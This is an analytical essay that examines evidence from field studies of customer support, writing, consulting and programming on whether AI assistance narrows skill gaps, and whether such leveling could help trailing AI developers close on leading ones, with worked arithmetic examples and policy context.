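# Does AI assistance level skill differences and help lagging AI research teams catch up?

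## What is being claimed, and what would count as catching up?

Skill leveling occurs when AI assistance raises the output of weaker workers by a larger proportion than that of stronger workers doing the same kind of work, so the ratio between their outputs shrinks. Economists found this in several early field studies of generative AI, including one of customer-support agents in which the least experienced gained most. Skill amplification is the opposite effect, in which stronger workers gain proportionally more and the ratio grows. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of a person or team, so an uplift of 1 means no effect.

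AI companies are workplaces as well. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that AI systems now produce most of the code inside the companies that build them. If leveling happens there too, it might help the trailing developers, whose best models are behind the frontier of capability, to close in on the leading developers, whose best models are at it. An argument to that effect needs four claims to be true:

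1. AI help raises the output of weaker workers by a larger proportion than that of stronger ones.
2. The same holds among people who do machine-learning research.
3. The gains of individual researchers add up to a gain for the whole laboratory.
4. Trailing laboratories gain more than leading ones.

The early field studies provide evidence about the first claim but no direct evidence for the other three, each of which could be false even if all the claims before it are true.

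### Ratios and differences

Suppose one worker produces 50 units a week and another 100, and AI raises the output of both by 20 percent. They now produce 60 and 120. The ratio is still two to one, so by the definitions above nothing has leveled and nothing has amplified, yet the absolute difference has grown from 50 units to 60. Other gains give other combinations:

| Gain of weaker / stronger worker | Output | Ratio | Difference |
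|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 / 100 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 20% / 20% | 60 / 120 | 2.00 | 60 |
| 30% / 20% (leveling) | 65 / 120 | 1.85 | 55 |
| 50% / 20% (leveling) | 75 / 120 | 1.60 | 45 |
| 10% / 20% (amplification) | 55 / 120 | 2.18 | 65 |

If a stronger worker produces twice as much as a weaker one, and AI raises the weaker worker's output by 30 percent and the stronger worker's by 20 percent, leveling has occurred but the absolute difference between them has grown. The difference shrinks only when the weaker worker's percentage gain, divided by the stronger worker's, exceeds the ratio of the stronger worker's starting output to the weaker worker's. In this example, the weaker worker would have to gain more than 40 percent. A study that reports larger percentage gains for novices may therefore describe a workplace where the novices ended up further behind in units of output.

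Researchers estimate such effects mainly in two ways. In a randomized trial, they randomly choose who may use the AI, so the two groups are otherwise the same on average and the difference in their output is the effect. In a staggered rollout, an employer gives the tool to different groups at different dates. Researchers then compare each group's change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues who don't yet have it, assuming both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

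Neither design works for whole laboratories, because there are only a few frontier developers and nobody can randomly assign AI to them. A trial inside a company is possible but laborious. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest randomized comparisons of human and AI work as one way to track automation, but judge that these take far more effort than surveys that ask employees to estimate their own speed-up. Evidence about laboratories is therefore mostly indirect.

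### From the researcher to the laboratory

Chan, Padarath and colleagues break AI research into stages. Researchers come up with ideas, such as whether a technique might improve performance or what causes an odd behaviour in a model, and choose among them. They design experiments by writing and debugging code and putting together data. They then run the experiments, spreading large ones over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Big training runs can require rules of thumb and intervention on the spot. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to new ideas.

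Of these stages, AI has gone furthest in coding, through coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks under a person's direction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps with monitoring training runs. They also note that existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mostly cover software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about its own staff. According to these figures, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

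Neither figure is an uplift. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them coding and 60 of them waiting for experiments and thinking about the results. An AI that doubles the speed of coding saves 20 days, so the uplift for the project is 1.25, however much of the code the AI wrote. Adding up individual gains can therefore overstate the gain for a laboratory. Even if all its programmers become twice as fast, slow experiments may still limit its progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues list computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs among the factors that could have this effect.

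If AI assistance levels skill differences within one laboratory, whether it also helps a trailing laboratory catch up depends on why that laboratory trails. Developers differ in the number and skill of their staff, in data, in compute (the computing power used for experiments and training runs), and in know-how, some of which is tacit, meaning that skilled people use it but nobody has written it down. Skill leveling affects staff skill and perhaps know-how, but it doesn't provide more chips. A developer whose staff are as good as the leader's, and which trails because it has a tenth of the hardware, has no reason to expect leveling to close the gap.

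Even if two laboratories differ only in their people, AI that levels differences between researchers will level the difference between the laboratories by less. In an invented example, two laboratories have 100 researchers each, and a strong researcher produces 100 units while a weak one produces 50. The leader has 80 strong researchers and the trailing laboratory has 50, so their total outputs are 9,000 and 7,500. If AI raises the output of weak researchers by 40 percent and of strong ones by 10 percent, which is pronounced leveling, the totals become 10,200 and 9,000. The trailing laboratory rises from 83 percent of the leader's output to 88 percent. If both laboratories had the same mix of strong and weak researchers, their relative output would not change.

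The example also assumes that both laboratories use the same AI, but often they do not. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that companies first use the systems relevant to AI research internally, and that much automation could happen there before outsiders see it.

### Measuring the distance between developers

Output per researcher is hard to observe from outside, so comparisons of developers usually rest on their models. A single benchmark works poorly for this because the best models eventually all score near 100 percent and can no longer be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score for general capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index explains that the method uses models tested on more than one benchmark to compare the benchmarks' difficulty, and that a model scores higher for doing well on the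 harder ones. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart.

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from published results, without assumptions about a model's release date, maker or compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) scores 150.

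A ten-point difference can look large or small depending on the test. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult benchmarks on this scale (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from a model at 140 to one at 150 should raise the score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Under the formula, ten points anywhere on the scale multiply the odds (the expected score divided by the shortfall from a perfect score) by a little over two on WeirdML and by about eight on ARC-AGI.

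The index has no natural zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes its scale as chosen for easy interpretation. Calling GPT-5 "15 percent more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore as meaningless as calling a day at 30 degrees Celsius twice as warm as one at 15. Because the ratio that defines leveling among workers can't be calculated from this index, two other measures take its place. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between two developers' best models on a given date. The time lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level and the trailing developer reaching it.

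The gap between two developers in points and the lag between them in months can change differently. Suppose the leader scores 150 and the trailing developer 140, and both improve by 10 points a year. The gap is 10 points and the lag is twelve months. If AI doubles the pace of research at both, to 20 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points but the lag falls to six months. Measured by lag, the distance has halved, although the trailing developer has gained no points on the leader. If the lag instead stays at twelve months while both improve at the doubled pace, the gap widens to 20 points.

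For the four claims, catching up means that the trailing developer's models improve faster than the leader's, so the gap in points shrinks. A shorter lag in time does not establish this, because lags also shorten when everyone progresses faster. A government can still use the lag to judge how long a dangerous capability will stay in few hands, and most people quote the distance as a lag. For example, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by four months.

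Both measures have limits. Epoch AI reports each score with a 90 percent interval, so a small gap may be noise. An index of benchmark scores covers only models that someone has tested, which leaves out whatever a company is using internally. It also measures what a model can do, which gives little direct evidence of how productive the laboratory behind it is. According to the paper on the method, a sudden acceleration in the index could be a sign that AI has begun to automate AI research.

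### Why governments have a stake in the answer

Several published proposals treat a share in AI's benefits as a reason for countries to accept common rules on its development. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis say one motive for sharing is that leading states could make access conditional on adopting common governance frameworks. They distinguish access to finished AI systems from the sharing of development resources, such as compute, datasets, expertise and information about training procedures. They have security concerns about sharing development resources because recipients could use them to build their own AI. Access to finished systems seems more tractable to them, provided there are safeguards against misuse.

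An older proposal has the same structure. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology race between a leader and a laggard. The laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls in a middle range.

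*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a scheme of this kind that uses advanced chips as the inducement, rather than models or discoveries. States could import the chips only if their regulation of frontier AI had international certification.

Access to a finished AI system is clearly distinct from the resources to develop one when the system does something other than AI research. A model that screens X-rays or drafts contracts benefits the recipient without making it a competitor in AI. A model that writes and debugs machine-learning code is also research labour. If trailing laboratories gain more from that labour than leading ones, giving them access shrinks the leader's lead, so the leader gives up more and the recipient gains more than with other systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, this would also shift the gap on which the pact depends.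 If leading laboratories gain more, the leader gives up less by granting access, and a country that hoped to use it to catch up would be disappointed.

Governments already bargain over access to AI models, but so far for other purposes. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Days later, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use such models, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The report gives cyber defence as the purpose and mentions no promise about AI development in return. The administration soon lifted the controls, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to *Trump puts allies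 on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. That power protects a leader less when the model is used for research, because a laboratory that loses access keeps the results it already has, whereas a bank that used the model to scan its software for flaws loses that help immediately.

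## Who gained most in the field studies of support, writing, consulting and coding?

The evidence for skill leveling comes mainly from five early studies of customer-support agents, people who write at work, management consultants and two groups of programmers. In each study, the less skilled or less experienced workers gained most. Two experiments published in 2026 also found leveling, and in one, AI help seems to have made the best workers perform worse. All seven studies involved routine or well-specified work.

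### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a Fortune 500 software company whose support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from American small-business owners by chat. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, partly because only two trainers could teach people to use it. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the assistant.

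The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT family. The assistant's maker had trained the model further on past customer conversations, labeled with how quickly the agent solved the problem and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured output as problems solved per hour, which averaged 1.97 before the assistant arrived. When they adjusted only for month and location, agents with the assistant solved 24 percent more, partly because those agents had already been solving more than the ones who never received it. When they compared each agent with their own earlier record and adjusted for experience gained in the meantime, the estimated effect fell to 15 percent. Agents finished chats faster and handled more at once,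 while the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average.

Support agents who ranked in the lowest fifth on an index of speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction solved 36 percent more problems per hour with the assistant, roughly 1.9 instead of 1.4. The highest fifth gained nothing. Agents with less than a month in the job gained 0.7 problems per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

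The best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant.

These figures come from the November 2024 version. In their 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,179 agents, reported an average gain of 14 percent and a gain of 34 percent for novice and low-skilled workers, and wrote only that quality "may" fall at the top. In the later version, less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and the 36 percent gain applies to the lowest fifth by skill. Both sets of numbers come from the same rollout, so they are one finding.

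### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, ran an online randomized trial with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. Experienced professionals from the same occupation graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

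On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 16. Quality rose by 18 percent, or 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). People with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points, while those with a high grade kept theirs, and both groups saved about ten minutes. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 draft had 444 participants and almost the same average effects.

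Most people who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. Those who spent longer editing got no better grades, and ChatGPT's raw output earned about the same grades as the texts its users submitted. Grades converged largely because many of the texts came from the same program. Noy and Zhang also point out that ChatGPT may be unusually useful for tasks like these, which called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require precise facts or inside knowledge of a company.

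### Consulting and programming

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (a 2023 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2026), tested the effect of GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that the model does well and tasks that it does badly. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the results for tasks inside that boundary. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and their work was more than 40 percent higher in quality. Those who had performed worse at the start improved by about 43 percent, and those in the top half by 17 percent. The gap between the groups therefore shrank in proportion. It also shrank in points, unless the top half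 had started with more than two and a half times the others' score.

The experiment also included a task beyond the model's competence, and access to GPT-4 lowered consultants' performance on it. The gains of 43 and 17 percent therefore apply only to work that the model could do. Gains could be much smaller, or zero, in a job that mixes both kinds of task, and these two percentages don't measure who would lose most from the model's mistakes.

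Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited software engineers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished about twice as quickly as those without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count this among the studies in which lower-skill workers accounted for most of the improvement. But one short, self-contained task is a poor guide to work on a large program that other people wrote.

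Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 software developers at work in three field experiments. According to Cruces and colleagues, access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent on average, and by more among less experienced developers. This is the best early evidence on programmers because the study is large and counts real work. However, the number of completed tasks does not by itself show how large each task was or how well it was done.

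The tools in these studies are now old, so the percentages are outdated as measures of what today's tools add. The support agents used a GPT model that predates ChatGPT, the writers used GPT-3.5 and the consultants used GPT-4. All the studies tested assistants that suggested text or code, rather than coding agents, which raise separate questions.

### Newer experiments at Alibaba and in Argentina

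*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the Chinese company Alibaba at Taobao, its main shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant built on its own Qwen models. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution.

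The average effects across everyone with access were small. Agents identified the problem 8 percent faster, whole chats became 1 percent shorter, and customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. About 38 percent of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that share.

Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. They estimate that access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest, where the share of customers who came back rose by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted the top agents' routines. Agents at Taobao handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly.

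Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. They ran their experiment outside firms because any one firm tends to hire people with similar schooling. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina each read an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, with a report attached. They had to reply with a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

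Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less. AI narrowed the gap to 0.14, closing about three quarters of it. The less educated participants improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same case without AI. The gap between the education groups was 0.30 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant and 0.20 among those who had just used it, a difference that could easily be chance. The less educated kept a modest gain of 0.17 standard deviations. Access to AI clearly leveled the answers people handed in with its help, but there is no clear evidence that it leveled what they could do alone.

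Among participants who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, Cruces and colleagues found that those who spent little time on the task did as well on it as those who spent longer. But they scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on the follow-up, when they no longer had the assistant. The comparison is not randomized, since participants chose how long to spend.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found more encouraging evidence at the support centre. When the software failed, agents still did better than before they had first used it, especially those with longer exposure. If a laboratory that rents its AI from a competitor lost access, it would lose any leveling that depends on the tool but keep the skills its staff had learned.

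### Room at the top of the scale

Scores with a maximum can make leveling look larger than it is. A writer who earns 6 out of 7 without help can gain at most one point, while a writer who earns 3 can gain four. If AI improved both texts equally, the grades would still move closer together. The high scorers in Noy and Zhang's experiment, whose grades stayed the same, may have been limited in this way, although they did finish faster.

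Cruces and colleagues checked for such a ceiling in their data. With AI, 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10. Most participants had room to improve, so a ceiling can't explain most of the narrowing. But because more of the better-educated group scored near the maximum, the true gap with AI was probably somewhat wider than the measured 0.14.

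The best support agents gained nothing from the assistant, and a ceiling on the measure is unlikely to be the reason. Problems solved per hour has no maximum score, and new agents who had the assistant from their first day were solving more than three per hour after five months, well above the average of about two before the rollout. Research has no maximum score either, so any leveling that comes from a grading scale would not carry over to a laboratory.

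### Sorting workers by past performance

Past performance reflects both skill and luck. If researchers pick out the agents with the lowest ratings last month, some of them had a bad month, and their ratings will tend to rise the next month with or without AI. Some of the best-rated agents were lucky, and their ratings will tend to fall. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks like leveling. To separate the two, researchers need a control group sorted the same way.

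Noy and Zhang had such a group, and it gives an idea of the size of the problem. Among participants without ChatGPT, the correlation between the first grade and the second was 0.41. If grades are equally spread on both tasks, the expected distance from the average on the second task is

expected distance on task 2 = correlation × distance on task 1

If two people's grades on the first task differ by two points, their expected difference on the second task is about 0.8 points without AI (0.41 × 2) and about 0.3 points in the ChatGPT group, where the correlation was 0.14. In a study without a control group, AI would appear to have closed 1.7 points of the gap, but about 1.2 of those points would have disappeared anyway, and AI accounts for the other 0.5. Noy and Zhang's conclusion still holds because they compared the two groups, but AI's effect is much smaller than the total narrowing.

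The results by rating group at Alibaba are much less certain. The table shows the average ratings of agents who had the assistant, before and during the experiment, alongside the effect Ni and colleagues estimate for each group.

| Agents by earlier rating | Rating before | Rating with access | Change | Estimated effect of access | Share of chats in which agents used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
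| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 | 39.3% |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 | 25.3% |
| Third | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 | 21.9% |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 18.0% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 18.3% |

The estimated effects are close to the simple change over time. If Ni and colleagues had subtracted the change among control agents with equally low ratings, who would also have recovered from a bad month, the estimate for the lowest fifth should have been well below 0.80. Their regression controls for fixed differences between agents and for daily changes that affect everyone, but its listed terms include no separate trend for each fifth. The recovery of unlucky agents and the decline of lucky ones would therefore both count as effects of the AI.

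The estimated effect of actually using the assistant is another reason for doubt. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would raise the ratings of the lowest fifth of agents by 2.14 points, from 2.18 to about 4.3. That is above the average of the best-rated fifth before the experiment, which is hard to believe from a tool that only drafts the opening of a conversation.

The small average effect of 0.04 does not have this problem, because it compares all the agents with access to all those without. The evidence of harm to the top agents is weaker than it first appears. The rise in returning customers and the slower replies are stronger evidence than the fall in ratings, because Ni and colleagues did not use those two measures to sort the agents. But agents who had easy customers one month may have harder ones the next, which could affect those measures too.

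Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for regression to the mean at the software company and found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents after the rollout. Regression to the mean alone would have raised the bottom third's output but lowered the top third's, so it cannot explain the whole pattern, though some of the extra gain at the bottom could still be a recovery from bad months. Regression to the mean could also have affected the consultants' gains of 43 and 17 percent, because the consultants were also split by earlier performance. That depends on whether the percentages compare them with a control group or with their own earlier scores.

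Sorting people by experience or education instead of a past score avoids the problem, because neither is a matter of luck. Support agents with less than a month's service gained most, even after Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for their skill ranking. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Cruces and colleagues found them among less educated adults. These three results are the strongest evidence for leveling, and they make it unlikely that the pattern is an illusion. Gains among groups sorted by earlier performance are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect.

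### Who used the tool

When an employer offers a tool, a group's gain depends on how often its members use it and how much each use helps. If weaker workers use the tool twice as often as stronger ones, it will narrow the gap in their output even when each use helps everyone equally.

At Alibaba, agents in the lowest-rated fifth used the assistant in 39.3 percent of their chats, and those in the highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3 percent. Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a problem by 6.6 percent in the lowest fifth and 4.0 percent in the highest. If they had used it in every chat, the estimated cuts would be about 17 and 18 percent. On this measure, the lowest-rated agents gained more than the highest-rated because they used the assistant more often. The largest gains per use, up to about 46 percent, were among agents in the middle of the range.

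*Generative AI and labour productivity* describes a similar pattern among programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company that introduced a coding assistant called CodeFuse in 2023. The gains were statistically significant mainly among junior staff. Senior programmers accepted the same share of the tool's suggestions as juniors but used it less.

Differences in how much workers use AI can also disappear with time. In the American support centre, experienced agents at first followed the assistant's suggestions less often than newcomers did, but within months the rates were similar. In companies where AI already writes most of the code, strong and weak programmers both use it heavily, so any leveling that comes from weaker staff using AI more will have largely disappeared.

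More frequent use doesn't fully explain the larger gains. In Argentina, less educated participants gained more than more educated ones, even though a smaller share of those with access used the assistant (81 percent against 86 percent). The less educated participants were also ten percentage points more likely to paste its text into their answer unchanged.

### Speed and quality

In the experiments that measured speed separately from quality, weaker workers' larger gains were mostly in quality. Noy and Zhang's weak and strong writers both saved about ten minutes, but only the weak writers' grades improved. In Argentina, more educated participants saved about 1.5 minutes on a task that took just over ten, and less educated participants saved about one minute, a difference that could be due to chance. At Alibaba, every group identified problems faster, but the middle groups gained most.

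The uplift estimated from these results depends on whether it is based on grades or time. The strong writers' texts were no better with ChatGPT, but if these writers took the average 27 minutes without it and saved ten minutes with it, they could write about 1.6 times as many texts in a day. An estimate based only on grades would miss that gain, and one based only on time would miss the leveling in quality.

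Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure problems solved per hour, which combines speed and quality but depends on a judgement of whether each problem was solved. This figure didn't change for the best agents, because they handled slightly more chats and solved a slightly smaller share of them. A support centre may accept that trade-off, but it could be a bad one for a research group, because a subtle mistake in an experiment can waste more time than the AI saved and may go unnoticed for months. The quality checks at Alibaba ended after three days, and the graders of the writing tasks judged only the finished text.

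## Why would AI help weaker workers more, and when does that reverse?

Who gains most from AI depends on how its contribution combines with the worker's existing skill. An AI may do a task itself to a certain standard, amplify the worker's skill, or produce work that is sometimes wrong and leave the worker to find the mistakes. Simple formulas show how each affects the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

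### Floors, additions and multipliers

Suppose two workers produce 40 and 80 units when they work alone, and an AI can do the same task at a level of 60. If each worker hands in whichever is better, their own work or the AI's, then

output = the larger of skill and AI level

With an AI that can produce 60, the weaker worker now produces 60 and the stronger one still produces 80. The AI raises people below its level to that level and does nothing for people already above it. An AI that could produce only 30 would help neither worker. An AI that could produce 90 would bring both to 90, and their difference in skill would no longer affect their output.

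AI might instead add the same amount to everyone's output:

output = skill + AI's contribution

With a contribution of 20, the two workers produce 60 and 100. The weaker worker's output rises 50 percent and the stronger one's rises 25 percent, so this is leveling, although they are still 40 units apart.

Finally, AI might make every hour of skilled work more productive, for instance by taking over the typing and the looking-up:

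output = skill × multiplier

With a multiplier of 1.5, they produce 60 and 120. The ratio stays the same and the difference grows.

| How AI contributes | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 80 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Floor at 60 | 60 | 80 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Adds 20 | 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 60 | 120 | 2.00 | 60 |

With AI, the weaker worker goes from 40 to 60 in every case. A study of novices alone couldn't distinguish these mechanisms, because they differ only in their effect on the best workers.

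Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, prove a general version of the fixed addition, which they call skill homogenization. In their model, the AI writes a draft and the worker edits it. A novice and an expert who give the same AI the same prompt get equally good drafts, so the expert's advantage comes only from editing. The absolute spread in output therefore stays the same while the average rises, which makes the spread smaller relative to the average. In the example, the standard deviation stays at 20 while the average rises from 60 to 80, so the relative spread falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

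Chen and Meng acknowledge that this is elementary arithmetic, but their assumption that AI adds to skill rather than multiplying it needs evidence. They cite the customer-support study, where the weakest agents gained about a third and the best gained almost nothing. That result rules out a plain multiplier, which would give everyone the same percentage gain. A fixed addition doesn't fit well either, because it would have given the best agents the same increase as the weakest, about half a problem more per hour. The result fits better if AI sets a minimum level of performance that the best agents already exceeded. That explanation also fits the writing experiment, in which most people handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

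Chen and Meng estimate that AI adds an amount equal to 53 percent of the average worker's output, which would cut the relative spread in output by about a third. They chose this value to make their model match the narrowing in the early studies, so it doesn't independently confirm those studies.

AI may also both multiply output and add a fixed amount. If it raises each worker's output by 25 percent and then adds 10 units, the two workers go from 40 and 80 units to 60 and 110. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.83, while the difference grows from 40 to 50. Chen and Meng write that the relative spread shrinks in such cases only if the fixed part is large enough compared with the multiplied part. That condition seems unnecessary under their formula. A fixed addition is always a larger percentage of a smaller output, so any addition above zero lowers the ratio, however large the multiplier.

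Skill amplification therefore needs something other than a large multiplier that is the same for everyone. One possibility is that the AI is useful only in combination with skill. Chen and Meng show that their result reverses when AI and skill are complements in this sense. In the most extreme case,

output = the smaller of skill and AI level

If the AI improves from 40 to 80, the weaker worker stays at 40 and the stronger one goes from 40 to 80. Chen and Meng suggest that AI and skill are complements in difficult medical diagnosis, complex legal strategy and system architecture design. They don't test this, and say that the data needed, which would follow workers within one occupation and one task, don't yet exist at scale. They also limit their claim to single tasks. In a job that mixes both kinds of task, AI could narrow or widen skill gaps, depending on how much time each kind takes.

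### Passing on the habits of the best workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI assistant helped weaker support agents more because it had learned from the strongest ones. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend time solving the wrong problem. Much of what they do well, such as calming an angry customer, is hard to write down as a rule. The assistant's training chats were labeled to show which ones top performers had handled, so the model could learn these habits from examples and suggest them to newcomers. The best agents gained little because the assistant suggested what they already did.

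Three findings from the support centre are consistent with this account. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, the weaker agents' messages came to read more like those of the stronger ones, and agents kept some of their gains when the software was down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence on the messages suggestive. The first finding could also reflect differences between the agents, because they chose how closely to follow the suggestions. Leveling does not require an AI that has learned from the best people in the same workplace, since the grades of Noy and Zhang's writers converged when they used an ordinary version of ChatGPT.

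If AI narrows skill gaps by spreading strong workers' practices, it can only do so where someone already does the task well and the model was trained on records of their work. It also helps to know quickly which attempts succeeded. Customer support meets all these conditions. The average chat lasts about 40 minutes, and the company stores it and records whether the agent solved the problem.

The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, perhaps because agents could already handle the common ones. A problem that one agent sees twice a year may appear hundreds of times in the records of thousands of agents. But when the system had too little training data for a situation, it made no suggestion and the agent had to reply alone. The system therefore helped most with problems that an individual agent rarely saw but that appeared often in the company's records.

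Machine-learning research includes many familiar problems, such as common bugs and standard statistical tests, and a model can pass on good habits for these. But when nobody has answered a question yet, there is no top performer for the model to learn from. A model also cannot pass on the best method if it is known only inside one laboratory and the model never trained on that laboratory's records.

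AI assistance could also shrink the supply of good examples for training later models. The best support agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if these agents contribute less original text, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems.

### When the worker has to catch the errors

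The floor formula assumes that each worker hands in the better of two pieces of work, which requires knowing which one is better. Suppose instead that workers start from the AI's answer, leave it alone when it is right, and correct it when they notice that it is wrong:

success rate = p + (1 − p) × c

A worker using AI succeeds on a share p + (1 − p)c of tasks, where p is the share the AI gets right and c is the share of its errors that the worker catches and corrects. Suppose a weaker worker succeeds on 50 percent of tasks unaided and catches 20 percent of the AI's errors, while a stronger worker succeeds on 90 percent and catches 80 percent. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the weaker worker reaches 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76 percent and the stronger one 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94 percent, so the gap falls from 40 points to 18. If the AI is right only 30 percent of the time, they reach 44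 and 86 percent, and the gap grows to 42 points.

| AI is right on | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 30% of tasks | 44% | 86% | 42 |
| 45% of tasks | 56% | 89% | 33 |
| 70% of tasks | 76% | 94% | 18 |
| 95% of tasks | 96% | 99% | 3 |

Under this formula, the workers differ only on the tasks that the AI gets wrong, so skill matters less as the AI becomes more reliable. With these numbers, AI helps the weaker worker if it is right on more than 37.5 percent of tasks, but helps the stronger worker only if it is right on more than half. Between those two levels, AI helps the weaker worker and harms the stronger one.

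With an AI that is right 30 percent of the time, both workers would do better to ignore it. The stronger worker is more likely to notice this. If that worker goes back to working alone while the weaker one keeps using the AI, their success rates are 90 and 44 percent, a gap of 46 points.

The formula counts every error a worker catches as corrected. If the worker instead redoes the task alone and succeeds only at the usual unaided rate, the results are 73 and 92 percent with the better AI and 37 and 80 percent with the worse one. The gaps are about 19 and 43 points, so the conclusion doesn't change.

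Which workers AI helps more depends largely on whether stronger workers are better at catching errors. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. It also cites a study by Roldán-Monés of a university debating competition, in which abler students gained more from AI because they used its information better.

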